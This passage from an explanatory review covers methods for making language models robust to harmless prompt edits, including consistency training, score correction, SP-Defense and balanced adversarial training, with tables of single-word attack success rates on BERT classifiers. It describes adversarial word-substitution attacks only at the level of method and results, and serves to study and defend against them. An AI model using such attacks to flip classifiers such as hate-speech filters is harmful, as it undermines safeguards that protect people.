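L₂ = (1/|S|) Σₛ KL(q_s ‖ q̄)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. If seven of ten wordings lead to "yes" and the three most confident of those set the target, the other four "yes" wordings and the three "no" wordings all move towards it. A smaller term keeps the confident wordings close to one another.

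Hejabi and colleagues tested this on 11 classification datasets with 4 to 15 wordings each. For Qwen2.5-3B, the chance that two wordings gave the same answer rose from 67% to 78%, and average F1 rose from 48 to 56 out of 100. For Llama 3.2 3B, agreement rose by 14 points. The first part of the objective alone raised Qwen's agreement as much as the full objective did, and raised F1 by only half a point less. Training took 3 to 23 hours per dataset, and the finished model needs only one run per prompt.

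When the majority answer is wrong, the method trains the model to be consistently wrong. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the majority answers had an F1 of 1.2. After training, Qwen's agreement rose from 85% to 87%, but its F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0.

The researchers also measured how training changed Qwen's final-layer hidden states just before the answer. The vectors for different wordings of the same item moved closer together on ten of the 11 datasets, with an average rise in cosine similarity of 0.04. To check whether all the vectors had simply become alike, the researchers compared the distance between classes with the spread within each class. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence implies another, the distance between the class averages rose from 0.028 to 0.032, while the average distance of items from their own class average fell from 0.022 to 0.018.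 The vectors did not all become alike on three similar datasets either.

That rules out the crudest failure, but the model could still miss a change in meaning, because two class averages can stay far apart while a sentence and its negation move closer together. The study varied only whole templates. It tested no meaning-changing edits and no edits to single words or characters, so the method's benefit for one-word edits is unknown.

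### Correcting the model's scores

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, start from the observation that random edits often shift a model's scores in a consistent direction. If M(x) is the score of an answer for prompt x and δ is a random edit, the average shift is

b = E[M(x + δ) − M(x)]

and the remedy is to subtract an estimate of it from the score.

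Suppose typos lower the score of "yes" by 2 on average and leave "no" unchanged. A "yes" that led by 1 now trails by 1, and adding 2 back restores its lead. But on a clean prompt, the same correction turns a "no" that led by 1 into a "yes". To limit such errors, Zhou and colleagues predict the shift from the hidden state using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small. They fit it to pairs of clean and edited prompts and don't need the correct labels. The correction has an exact formula and can become part of the model's last layer, so it adds almost no computation to a run.

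They tested three open models on tasks where edits to the text (typos, invisible characters and markup) had lowered accuracy by more than one point. The table averages the published results for each task, in percentage points of balanced accuracy. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of prompts that must contain such edits before the correction does more good than harm.

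| Model | Loss from the edits | Gain on edited prompts | Loss on clean prompts | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.7 | 11.1 | 13.4 | 55% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 23.0 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 50% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 30% |

For Llama and Olmo, the correction is hard to justify unless about half of all prompts are damaged. It works better against layout changes, where its benefits equal its harms when 14–24% of prompts are damaged. Adding a penalty to the regression can protect clean prompts, but the correction then helps edited prompts less.

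For tasks with written answers, the researchers applied a similar correction to Qwen's hidden states. On school mathematics problems, applying it at layer 8 recovered 69% of the loss, but applying it at layer 32 made the loss much worse. These results are preliminary, and the researchers tested no edits that should change the answer. A correction fitted only to harmless edits might also cancel part of the shift that a meaningful word causes.

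### Retraining a classifier against single-word changes

SP-Defense, a retraining method from Xu and colleagues, is the only remedy here designed for single-word changes. It trains an existing classifier further on sentences that have one word replaced but keep their original label. The new word may be random, predicted from the gradient to cause an error, or typical of a different class. Retraining takes 20,000 more batches, and the classifier runs as fast as before.

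These results are for BERT on new texts. As before, ρ is the share of sentence-word pairs in which the word cannot flip the label.

| Texts | ρ before | ρ after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 90.1% | 94.1% | 82.7% | 33.7% |
| Film reviews | 77.2% | 83.1% | 93.5% | 61.8% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 76.6% | 80.5% | 82.1% | 68.8% |
| Hate speech | 71.4% | 92.5% | 92.1% | 64.4% |

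Accuracy on unedited texts changed by at most 1.3 points. The study's headline gain of 14.6 points in ρ was measured on training texts. On new texts, the average gain was 8.7 points, mostly because of the hate speech data. For distilBERT, a smaller model, the attack on the first set of film reviews succeeded as often as before.

The training sentences are a serious problem if the classifier needs to notice real changes in meaning. A positive review in which "dreadful" replaces "brilliant" is still labelled "positive", so the method trains the classifier to overlook such changes. Overlooking them also raises ρ, because the measure ignores meaning. After retraining, ρ was 99.8% on the training reviews, so the search found only about 60 words in a vocabulary of 30,000 that could still flip the average review. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the classifier still responded to words that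 should flip it.

### When stability training causes missed changes

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) measured both errors in *Balanced Adversarial Training*. They trained BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. One attack searched for a way to change the prediction by replacing words with synonyms, and could replace many words. The other searched for a single word that could be replaced with an antonym without changing the prediction.

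| Training | Accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| Random synonym swaps (SAFER) | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Examples from an attack (A2T) | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| Balanced | 84.0% | 26.7% | 35.5% |

SAFER removed most of the unwanted flips but caused more missed changes, and this increase did not show up in accuracy on ordinary sentences. With RoBERTa, missed changes rose further, from 56% to 67%. An earlier study of image classifiers, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), found the same pattern. The trade-off can be avoided, however, since A2T reduced synonym flips in BERT without increasing missed changes.

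Balanced training adds a term that pulls a sentence x towards a version with synonyms and pushes it away from a version with an antonym:

α · d(x, x_syn) + β · max(0, m − d(x, x_ant))

Here d is the distance between the model's vectors, and α and β set the weight of each part. The push stops once the antonym version is at least m away. Training this way reduced both errors compared with ordinary training, but it prevented fewer synonym flips than SAFER.

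The antonym figures include some correct responses. For example, a sentence that proposes going out may still imply outdoor activities when the weather is changed from "great" to "bad". The training also used the same kinds of synonyms and antonyms as the attacks, so other changes in meaning could still go undetected.

Chen and colleagues studied only classifiers. Ismailov and Asanova recommend the same principle for generative models. They suggest training that rewards a model for keeping its answer when an edit only adds noise, and for giving a new answer or refusing when the edit changes the task.

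### What to test again after a fix

The main test of a repaired model should use fresh edits to new prompts. The original prompts are a poor test because selecting them for their flips exaggerates how often they flip. Any rerun of them should include the old model for comparison. If an attack found the original flips, the tester should also repeat the search on the repaired model, because different edits may now cause flips.

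The test should include some types of edit that the fix never used. For example, a model trained on misspellings should also be tested on synonyms, confusable words and doubled spaces. Hejabi and colleagues similarly held back some of their templates, and agreement improved on those too.

The tester should also pair each harmless edit with one that changes the meaning, and score the response to the second edit against the new correct answer. The tester should run the original model on these meaning-changing edits too, since many models missed such changes before anyone tried to make them more stable. The test should include unedited prompts as well, because a correction like that of Zhou and colleagues can lower accuracy on them by more than it raises accuracy elsewhere.
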